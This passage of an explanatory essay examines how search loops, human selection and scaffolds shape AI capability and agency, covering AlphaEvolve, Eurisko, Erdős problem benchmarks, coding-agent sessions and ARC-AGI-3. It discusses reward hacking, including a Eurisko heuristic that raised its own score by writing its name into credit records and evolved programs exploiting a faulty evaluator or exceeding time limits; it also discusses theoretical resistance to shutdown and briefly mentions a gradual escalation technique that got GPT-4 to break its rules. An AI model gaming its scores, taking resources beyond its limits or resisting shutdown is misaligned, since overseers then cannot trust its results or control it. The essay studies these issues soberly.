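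The model on its own does not adapt when *h* is replaced. Its weights stay the same, so it still follows the same rule for turning prompts into proposals. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, although the policy together with its training process is. They treat a thermostat similarly. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Likewise, Google's scheduling formula would keep producing the same rankings if the scheduler began sending jobs to the lowest-ranked machine.

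But a language model is less rigid than a formula. Once the prompt lists memory use beside each program, the model will probably propose ways to save memory. Its proposals adapt through the prompt, although its weights stay fixed. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on whether the mechanism that must adapt is the weights alone or the weights together with everything the scaffold has put in the prompt.

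Kenton and colleagues accept that their answers depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a detailed model of a learning system contains two agents with different utilities, one that picks actions and one that estimates rewards, while a coarser model contains only one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the stronger objection that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so two descriptions of the same causal system can lead to opposite conclusions. It also calls their algorithm theoretical rather than practical. AlphaEvolve suits the test unusually well because a user can replace the evaluator at will, but whether the language model counts as an agent still depends on the description. The conclusion about the whole loop is firmer. The evaluator contains the goal but is not an agent under either description, because it is fixed code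 that does not adapt.

### How much of the search the model does

Kenton's test can identify the loop as an agent without showing which part does most of the search. On one reading, AlphaEvolve is a narrow optimizer that uses the model as a source of variation, much as biological evolution uses mutation. On another, the model has already done most of the search before it proposes anything, and the loop just collects the results.

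A simple count gives some support for crediting AlphaEvolve's results to the language model more than to the search around it. Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits, and by that measure keeping the best of about 4,000 proposals supplies only 12 bits, far too few to pick a working program out of random text. Building on earlier winners adds more, but thousands of samples can be enough only if most of the proposals are already sensible code.

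Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one variant, the scaffold gave the model the same starting program every time, so no proposal could build on another. Another variant used only a single small model. On the matrix task, averaged over three runs, both changes made the results clearly worse. The first change also hurt the search for ball arrangements. These results count against crediting either the model or the search alone. However, every variant kept the evaluator, because even a system that always starts from the same program needs scores to tell which output is best. The experiments therefore show the value of building on earlier programs but do not isolate the value of selection.

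Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a problem in analysis. The cheaper, weaker model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same point, but it cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. If calls were of similar length, its total cost was between a seventh and a fifteenth of the stronger model's. More selection made up for the weaker model on this problem, but on a harder one, about objects called Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs using only the strongest models also sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

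*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested whether evolutionary search is needed by comparing several such systems with two simpler methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Both did about as well as the evolutionary systems. Changing the space of programs to search did improve the mathematical results, and simple and complex methods benefited about equally, so some of the credit belongs to whoever sets up the problem.

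*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes part of this. It notes that the plain methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, in any of the areas tested, and it found the plain methods worse in the three areas it examined. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) supports a position between these two. It reports ten new records for packing circles, at a cost of $28, using a single script that calls the model once per round and keeps only the best program so far instead of an evolutionary database. This suggests that an elaborate database is sometimes unnecessary, but the script still builds on its best program and uses a separate program to verify results.

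Fair comparisons are scarce. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 related systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that no developers had compared their system with a random search on the same budget. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that no public version of AlphaEvolve allows matched reruns, so outsiders cannot easily check the developers' experiments. The evidence so far best supports the view that the model supplies most of the useful ideas, the evaluator filters them, and accumulating them over generations helps in some tasks but makes little difference in others.

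The programs that the loop evolves can also be optimizers. In the matrix task, the evaluator measured how few multiplications an evolved program achieved and how reliably it did so. The program itself minimized a different quantity, a loss to which the model's edits had added penalties for very large numbers and for numbers far from whole or half values. The outer search thus selected an inner search with its own objective, much as Hubinger and colleagues feared that training might. A programmer can compare these two objectives line by line because both are in code, but nobody can yet do the same for a search inside the model's weights.

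### Evaluator errors and the off switch

A loop of this kind selects programs for their scores, even when a high score comes from a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator for the 11-dimensional problem checked for overlaps with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds very small differences away. A program that squeezed in a 594th ball, with overlaps too small for the check to detect, would get the highest score yet. The scaffold would keep the program and show it to the model as an example to build on. The "record" would be false, even if no part of the system intended to produce a false result.

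In the matrix task, Novikov and colleagues guarded against a similar error by rounding each entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the procedure, so that only exact solutions counted. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical to the quality of the results. The classical warning about misspecified goals therefore applies directly to the loop, whichever reading of the search is correct.

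The claims about self-preservation fit AlphaEvolve much less well, because they depend on a final goal about the future. The evaluator scores a program on what it does when run, and the score doesn't depend on whether the loop will be running tomorrow. AlphaEvolve also compares only programs that it has already run. It doesn't predict the results of continuing and of stopping, then choose between them. A planner that did this and wanted the highest score anyone would ever reach might resist being switched off, because longer runs tend to find better programs.

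Resource acquisition is harder to classify. Each evolved search program has a fixed amount of time, and more time would usually help it find a better object. If a faulty evaluator let a program exceed its limit, that program would tend to score well and be used to generate later programs. The system would then be taking more resources than its operator allowed, as the theory predicts, but selection could have produced this behaviour without any foresight. It is doubtful that Bostrom's claim covers such a case, since he described agents that act on instrumental reasons they recognise. The operator's remedy is a time limit that programs cannot get round, whether or not foresight is involved.

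AlphaEvolve has also improved the technology it depends on, which is another of Bostrom's instrumental aims. It sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. But Google's engineers chose that task, and the evaluator measured only running time. If the evaluator had scored circle packings instead, the same loop would have had no tendency to speed up Gemini's training.

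None of this is much evidence about goals that the model itself might have. A proposal that served a hidden aim would survive if it also scored well, because the evaluator can't penalize what it doesn't measure. The evaluator does limit what the model can add to the database. People can also read a short formula before using it, but several hundred lines of evolved code are harder to inspect.

### The four questions

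The user set the goal by writing the evaluator and could also describe the problem in words. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may be that some problems are easier to state exactly. A mathematician can define an arrangement of balls in one line of text, but someone with a messier scientific question may work out what they meant only after seeing a high-scoring answer that they don't want.

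AlphaEvolve's search took place at several levels. People narrowed the problem, the model proposed code, and the scaffold selected which programs to develop without needing a person to choose. The evolved programs often ran searches of their own. No one has yet measured how much search, if any, happens inside the model.

The database of programs and scores persisted throughout a run, as did the evaluator and the model's weights, but the search did not update the weights. Each call to the model started from a new prompt. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* describes two other systems, EvoTune and TTT-Discover, that do update the model's weights while searching. In those systems, a new evaluator would change how the model itself makes proposals, so the model would have a much stronger claim to be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models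 on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would carry some of the results from the database into the weights.

Replacing the evaluator changes what the whole system searches for, while a different model mostly affects how far and how efficiently the search progresses. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, but that system used a different scaffold as well as different models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. A better evaluator is the most important replacement for safety. Later in 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*). An evaluator that required a proof would reject the false 594th ball. It would still accept a correct proof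 of the wrong statement, so the user would have to get the statement right.

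## Eurisko, Erdős problems and coding agents, where people select the results

AlphaEvolve used a scoring program to choose which candidates to develop. In many other systems a person helps choose the results, and outsiders see only what that person kept. An early example is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In July 1981 a fleet designed with Eurisko won the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on warships.

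Each ship involves about fifty factors and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every combination. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), describes how the program searched instead. Lenat gave it 146 concepts, such as acceleration and energy guns, each with a number for its worth. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and adjusted the numbers. It cut the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100, for example, after battles in which armour easily stopped them. It also turned the results into new heuristics, or rules of thumb. After about 10,000 simulated battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 light ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle Eurisko lost 50 ships and its opponent lost 19 out of 20.

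Lenat left the program running every night and read the results in the morning. He encouraged the ideas that looked most fruitful and weeded out mistakes. He later credited the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. Lenat recognised the importance of the rest, and he caught flawed rules that the program would have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting. The percentages are his impression, but they make sense only if choosing which ideas to pursue can matter more than producing them.

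Lenat's attention mattered because Eurisko's own scoring could reward a useless heuristic. He noticed one whose worth kept rising during a run, although it did nothing useful. It raised its worth by finding the concepts with the highest worth and writing its own name in the slot that recorded what had created each one.

In 1982 the organisers changed the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat won again because some of the heuristics from the first year were general enough to apply to the new game.

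In later online discussions, some people doubted that Eurisko worked as claimed. They distrusted Lenat's response to requests for the source code and complained that textbook authors and journalists had taken his word for it. One suggestion was that the program only simulated battles while Lenat did all the evaluating, and that he won because no rival had a simulator. Others replied that an outsider could hardly beat such dedicated players two years running unless the program was contributing something. The wins are good evidence that Lenat and Eurisko together could design fleets, but they don't show how much each contributed, because the tournament never tested Eurisko without Lenat, or Lenat with a plain simulator.

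### What repeated attempts can do

Even a person who contributes no ideas can change how capable a system looks. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Someone who makes 100 attempts and publishes the best one will therefore usually have a success to show, even though the system fails 98% of the time on average.

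Selecting results from many attempts works only if someone can recognise the successes. Suppose about 2 in 100 attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about 2 correct answers and 5 wrong ones (98 × 0.05 ≈ 5), so about 70% of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts will not improve that proportion.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If some tasks are easy for the system and others are beyond it, repetition helps much less than the average success rate suggests. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that an older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 6 of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. If every problem had a one-in-eight chance of being solved in each run, the two runs together should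 have solved about 11 different problems. They solved 8, because 4 problems were solved in both runs.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A better test comes from problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them unsolved. By 2026 AI companies had announced solutions to several, usually without disclosing how many attempts they had made. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the success rate. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 conjectures, still open in August 2026, that he considered difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check.

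Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems, but nobody steered the attempts or picked the best output.

Epoch AI then made further attempts using the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. It succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74, all four at problem 126, two of four at problem 1, and one of three at each of problems 548 and 571. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the full paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed.

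That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance, the probability of solving a given problem six times out of six would be less than one in a million, so the chance of success clearly differs between problems. A single attempt was usually enough for problems 74 and 126, while problems 548 and 571 were solved only because the attempts were repeated. Two to five attempts at each of the other 56 problems all failed, but this doesn't prove that Astra can't solve them. If Astra could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time.

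The price of a solution depends just as much on which attempts you count. The cheapest disproof of problem 74 cost $47. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five problems.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of these solutions in a single release of over 700 proofs. The solutions show that some system could solve several of the problems, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the failures.

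### How much the choosing adds

Perhaps selection only reveals what a model could already produce. If so, someone who picks the best of 100 outputs has contributed only the effort of looking through them. Testing this objection requires a way to measure selection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, proposed a way to measure optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by the preferences of the process that produced the result, then finds the share, *s*, that are at least as good as the actual outcome. The optimization power is −log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, so a result in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes represents 10 bits. The answer depends on how we count the possible outcomes. A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, makes this explicit by comparing results with a default distribution, which is what we would expect if nobody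 acted or if someone took a standard action.

We can measure what selection adds by using the model's own outputs as the default. If each output has a chance *p* of being of a given kind, the chance that at least one of *n* outputs is of that kind is at most *n* × *p*. A person keeps one of those *n* outputs, so the same limit applies to the one they keep. Choosing one of 100 outputs can therefore make a given kind of result at most 100 times more likely, which is log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. In the earlier example, selection raised the chance of success from 2% to 87%, which is a factor of 43, or 5.4 bits.

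A related formula measures how far selection shifts the whole range of outputs, averaged over the ones that people keep. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary outputs:

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula above, let *u* be the proportion of the model's outputs that score below the one kept. For a single output, *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, the density of *u* is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and the average of ln(*nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) under that density is the formula. With *n* = 100, it gives 3.6 in natural units, or 5.2 bits.

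The formula holds when the *n* outputs are independent draws from an unchanged model, the selector always keeps the highest-scoring output, and ties are negligible. When outputs tie, the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if the score is pass or fail and 2% of outputs pass, the true figure for 100 outputs is 4.3 bits. If a user comments on one output before requesting the next, the formula doesn't apply because the draws are no longer independent.

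The objection is nearly right when selection is a single choice among independent outputs. If a model would produce a certain proof once in a trillion attempts, taking the best of 100 raises the chance to at most one in ten billion. But "could already produce" is a weak standard, since a machine that types random letters could also produce the proof. Suppose that one in 2<sup>200</sup> random texts is a valid proof, compared with one in 2<sup>6</sup> of the model's outputs. The model then supplies 194 of the 200 bits needed to find a proof, and selection supplies the other 6. By this count, the model accounts for most of the result, as with AlphaEvolve, but a user who ran it once would have only a 1 in 64 chance of getting a proof.

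The objection fails when each choice affects what comes next. If a system gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts, so 440 complete attempts would almost certainly all fail. If a person instead checks each step, keeps a correct version and continues from there, 44 attempts per step, which is also 440 in total, give a 99% chance of getting through any one step and about a 91% chance of completing all ten. The system could already produce every step, but it would almost never have completed the task without a person selecting the correct ones.

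Lenat's mornings were more like this than like picking the best of 100. If he had chosen one of ten directions on each of 30 mornings, he could have supplied up to about 100 bits (30 × 3.3). These numbers are invented, and bits do not measure how much thought a choice took. Still, the example shows that the 60% he claimed isn't absurd just because Eurisko produced the designs.

### Research that no one wanted to keep

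Choosing one step at a time requires someone who can recognise a good step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do this itself. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 for calls to the model, separate funds for experiments, and five days, later extended to six, to write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

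They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the human authors' ideas. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

A second instance of the model reviewed each draft, as did several outside AI tools. The second instance never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether this reviewer recognised quality or simply rejected everything. Because it gave every draft the same verdict, its verdicts could not be used to select among them, however reasonable its comments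 were.

Two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. Before the runs, the researchers' collaborators had given a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate two papers would both fail about half the time. A further run on one of the questions, with a different model and scaffold, failed in much the same ways, which is more informative. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have influenced them, though neither paper was close to acceptance.

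### What developers keep

In everyday programming, the person who asks for the work usually decides which results to keep. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 59% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. People discarded most of the rest, and agents overwrote some of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a figure of 44% from an earlier release of the data, so the rate depends heavily on the period and the sample.

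In the sessions that used Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 46%, they objected to its work by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues used language models to identify the objections, so the exact figures are uncertain, but people clearly steer the agent often in these sessions.

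A written objection can give an agent more information than a choice among its outputs. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a one-line correction may contain more information than a choice among a million alternatives, which is 20 bits. When a developer writes that the agent must not change dates already in the database, she is adding to the goal as well as filtering the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this view of how people and agents divide the work. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's own product, Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A model classified these decisions too.

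Some people give up when a session runs into trouble. Anthropic found that 19% of such sessions by apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A collection of finished programs would leave these failures out and make the agent look better than it was for novices.

Inside companies, another person often reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the program) per engineer. Between early 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%.

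The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Final approval filtered out few pull requests. Developers merged 91% of them at first and 85% later. By the reasoning above, accepting 85% of changes can make any given kind of change at most 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 times more common, which is 0.23 bits of selection per decision. Reviewers may have contributed more through their comments, and authors had probably discarded many poor attempts before asking for a review.

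The company's experience may be unusual, since it gave developers unlimited access to AI tools. Evidence from public projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. In public AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of pull requests reviewed by people was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI than for the others. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on how they wrote it.

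### When choices become training data

In the examples so far, people have chosen among the model's outputs without changing the model, so its success rate has stayed the same. This changes if a developer uses those choices in post-training, for example by training the model to imitate the outputs that people kept. The developer can also train a second network, a reward model, to predict people's choices, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Baumann and colleagues suggest that ratings of whole coding sessions could help train such reward models.

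If the system that succeeds 2% of the time makes ten attempts at each of many tasks, and a person keeps the best attempt at each, the kept outputs succeed 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18% of the time. If training could make the model reproduce the kept outputs exactly, its success rate would rise to 18%. A second round would raise it to 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%. A person choosing the best of 100 attempts by the original system would get the same rate, but the trained model would reach it in a single attempt, with nobody choosing. Real training copies less perfectly, and the gain may not extend to new tasks.

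Training on the selected results builds people's choices into the model's weights. Someone who tests the trained model alone will rightly call the ability a property of the model, although people's choices put it there. The model also learns from people's mistakes in selection. If a checker accepts seven answers and five are wrong, as in the earlier example, training on all seven teaches mostly wrong answers. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the choices have become part of the training objective. Their question about whether a network acquires a goal of its own therefore applies to anything the choosers consistently favoured, even without noticing.

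### Counting the attempts that failed

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", that companies often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and that outsiders don't know how much human experts guided the search. OpenAI put the cost of finding ten new results at roughly $2,000 in an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This figure is hard to compare with Epoch AI's $10,000 per solution, because the problems were different and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the $2,000 includes attempts at problems that the model never solved.

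Developers should at least disclose how many runs they made, including pilot and abandoned runs. Peer review cannot replace this disclosure, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of being accepted at a conference, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues give this kind of selective reporting as a reason to distrust acceptances as evidence, and they disclose all five of their own runs, including two pilots.

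Readers also need to know the stopping rule, which determines when the attempts end. Suppose a researcher repeats an experiment until it succeeds, then reports one success out of the total number of attempts. If the true success rate is 2%, the reported rate will average about 8%, because a few lucky early successes pull the average up. Epoch AI's benchmark shows how much a limit can matter even without repetition. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the program that tracked spending used a cheaper model's prices, and every attempt could spend nearly twice the intended $300. Astra solved a third problem in that run for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the error and didn't count that solution, so the score is 2 instead of 3. They add that the agent saw the wrong figure for its remaining budget and might otherwise have paced its work differently.

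Finally, a report should name whoever chose the results and describe what else they did. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions, none of which supplied a research idea. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, gave the agents an extra day after seeing their drafts, and asked them to rewrite unreadable prose. Lenat's published account describes his role candidly but less completely, since "encouraging" a conjecture could mean anything from leaving it in the program to rebuilding the search around it. When readers share only the strangest posts by AI agents, many people make the selection, and nobody has a list of the posts they passed over.

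### Four questions about the chooser

The tournament rules defined winning for Eurisko, and Lenat decided to enter it. For the Erdős problems, the goal was a statement in Lean that the agent could not alter. The developers' goals were less fixed, since they often clarified what they wanted only after seeing something they didn't want. An executive set their company's target of doubling pull requests, which influenced what people asked for and approved, whether or not it appeared in a prompt.

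Searching and selecting were most clearly separate in the Erdős runs, where the agent looked for a proof and the Lean checker accepted or rejected it. Eurisko selected designs that did well in its simulated battles, but Lenat also selected, because he could see that a whole line of search was worthless.

Eurisko's heuristics and Lenat's wish to win both lasted from one tournament to the next. Separate attempts at an Erdős problem shared only the model's weights and the problem. At the software company, the code and the developers remained after each session ended. This matters for the classical claim that an agent will keep its goal stable. If a person discards every output that strays from a goal, the remaining outputs will look like the work of a single-minded agent, even if the model has no lasting goal.

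Nobody tested what would happen to the fleet if another person, or a coin flip, replaced Lenat. The software company came closer to this test when AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. Perhaps the human reviewers had been catching little that would have led to a reversal, or the AI reviewers caught the same things. The company changed too much else at the same time for anyone to tell. In the fixed Erdős run, no person did the selecting, and Astra worked towards a single theorem for 15 or 16 hours in each of its two successes. It still had help from a scaffold, which kept the statement in place and ran the model until it succeeded or ran out of budget.

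## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one model in two scaffolds

The Erdős results don't show how much the scaffold helped. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzle games in two scaffolds. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

### Games without instructions

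Each game described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes only after a move. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols that might hint at either. They kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it without having seen it before. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

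The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others quickly. An agent that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%. An agent that played efficiently but never finished the last level of a five-level game might score about the same, since the cap there is 67%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it won. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

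### What each scaffold kept

Models like Astra produce hidden reasoning before they reply. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model puts in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations into summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

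OpenAI had already complained about the official scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

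ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much hidden reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. With reasoning turned off, it raised the score by more than 61 points, even though there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so its handling of the conversation history probably matters a great deal too. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize uses a single run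 for each score, so chance may explain part of the difference.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as like-for-like because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. Its founders also had reason to distrust elaborate scaffolds. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one designed by people who had seen some of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% largely reflected the designers' ingenuity. This objection applies less to the Adapter, whose features are meant for long conversations in general. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use retained reasoning and sells them that way, so a scaffold without it tests a condition that its products don't impose.

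Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns how models compare under the same rules and the other concerns how well a product works. ARC Prize now publishes the two scores separately. It is a mistake to compare a score of one kind with a score of the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

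A classical planner keeps one model of the world and updates it as it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra could do this only through its notes, which it wrote in a compact shorthand it had invented for objects, rules and planned moves. With the Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. How closely the system resembled a planner over a whole game depended partly on settings outside the model's weights.

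### Thirty-two scaffolds

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested the components of a scaffold more systematically, writing five blocks of prompt text, for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, and trying all 32 combinations. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each combination had 100 questions and at most four steps per question.

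On HotpotQA, where scores run from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.047 with no blocks, 0.284 with tools alone and 0.210 with all five blocks. Tools alone beat every other combination. When Liu repeated the main comparisons with ten random seeds, tools alone averaged 0.233 and the full set averaged 0.177.

To give each block a main effect, Liu computed its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If *v*(*S*) is the score with the set of blocks *S*, the value of block *i* is

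$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(4-|S|)!}{5!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change from adding block *i*, taken over every order in which someone could add the five.

| Block | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

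The values in the HotpotQA column add up, apart from rounding, to 0.163, the difference between the full scaffold and the bare model. Planning lowered performance on both tests. On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which got 43% of answers correct, compared with 24% for the full set and 22% for tools alone.

The same block could help one model and hurt another. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family from 0.369 to 0.441. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model, scored almost the same with tools alone as with the full set of blocks.

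Some of the finer results look fragile. In the first run, structured reasoning lowered the score when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when planning and reflection were also present. Over ten seeds, that combination averaged only 0.170. The large effect of tools is also partly an artefact, because the tools block contained the command for submitting an answer. Planning and memory have little chance to help in only four steps, so the study doesn't conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 result, where an agent had to remember what it had learned over a long game.

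### From a model's answers to an agent's acts

Classical alignment theory is about what agents try to do as well as what they can do, and a scaffold can make an agent better at winning without changing what it tries to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and argue that a model's answers to questions are poor evidence of how agents built on it tend to act. Using the answers this way requires an assumption they call scaffold-generalization, that the answers match what the model does inside a scaffold.

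They compare this with personality tests. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave sociably elsewhere. For language models, they see a gap in what the model reads, as in the earlier case of the retirement email, and three others:

- An agent builds up actions from many small commands instead of choosing among listed options.
- It gets feedback and adjusts over many steps.
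- The scaffold's prompts and memory alter the reasoning itself.

Part of their evidence is that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different accounts of what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong. They also cite a technique that gradually escalates a conversation. It got GPT-4 to break its rules 56% of the time, which no single answer would have revealed.

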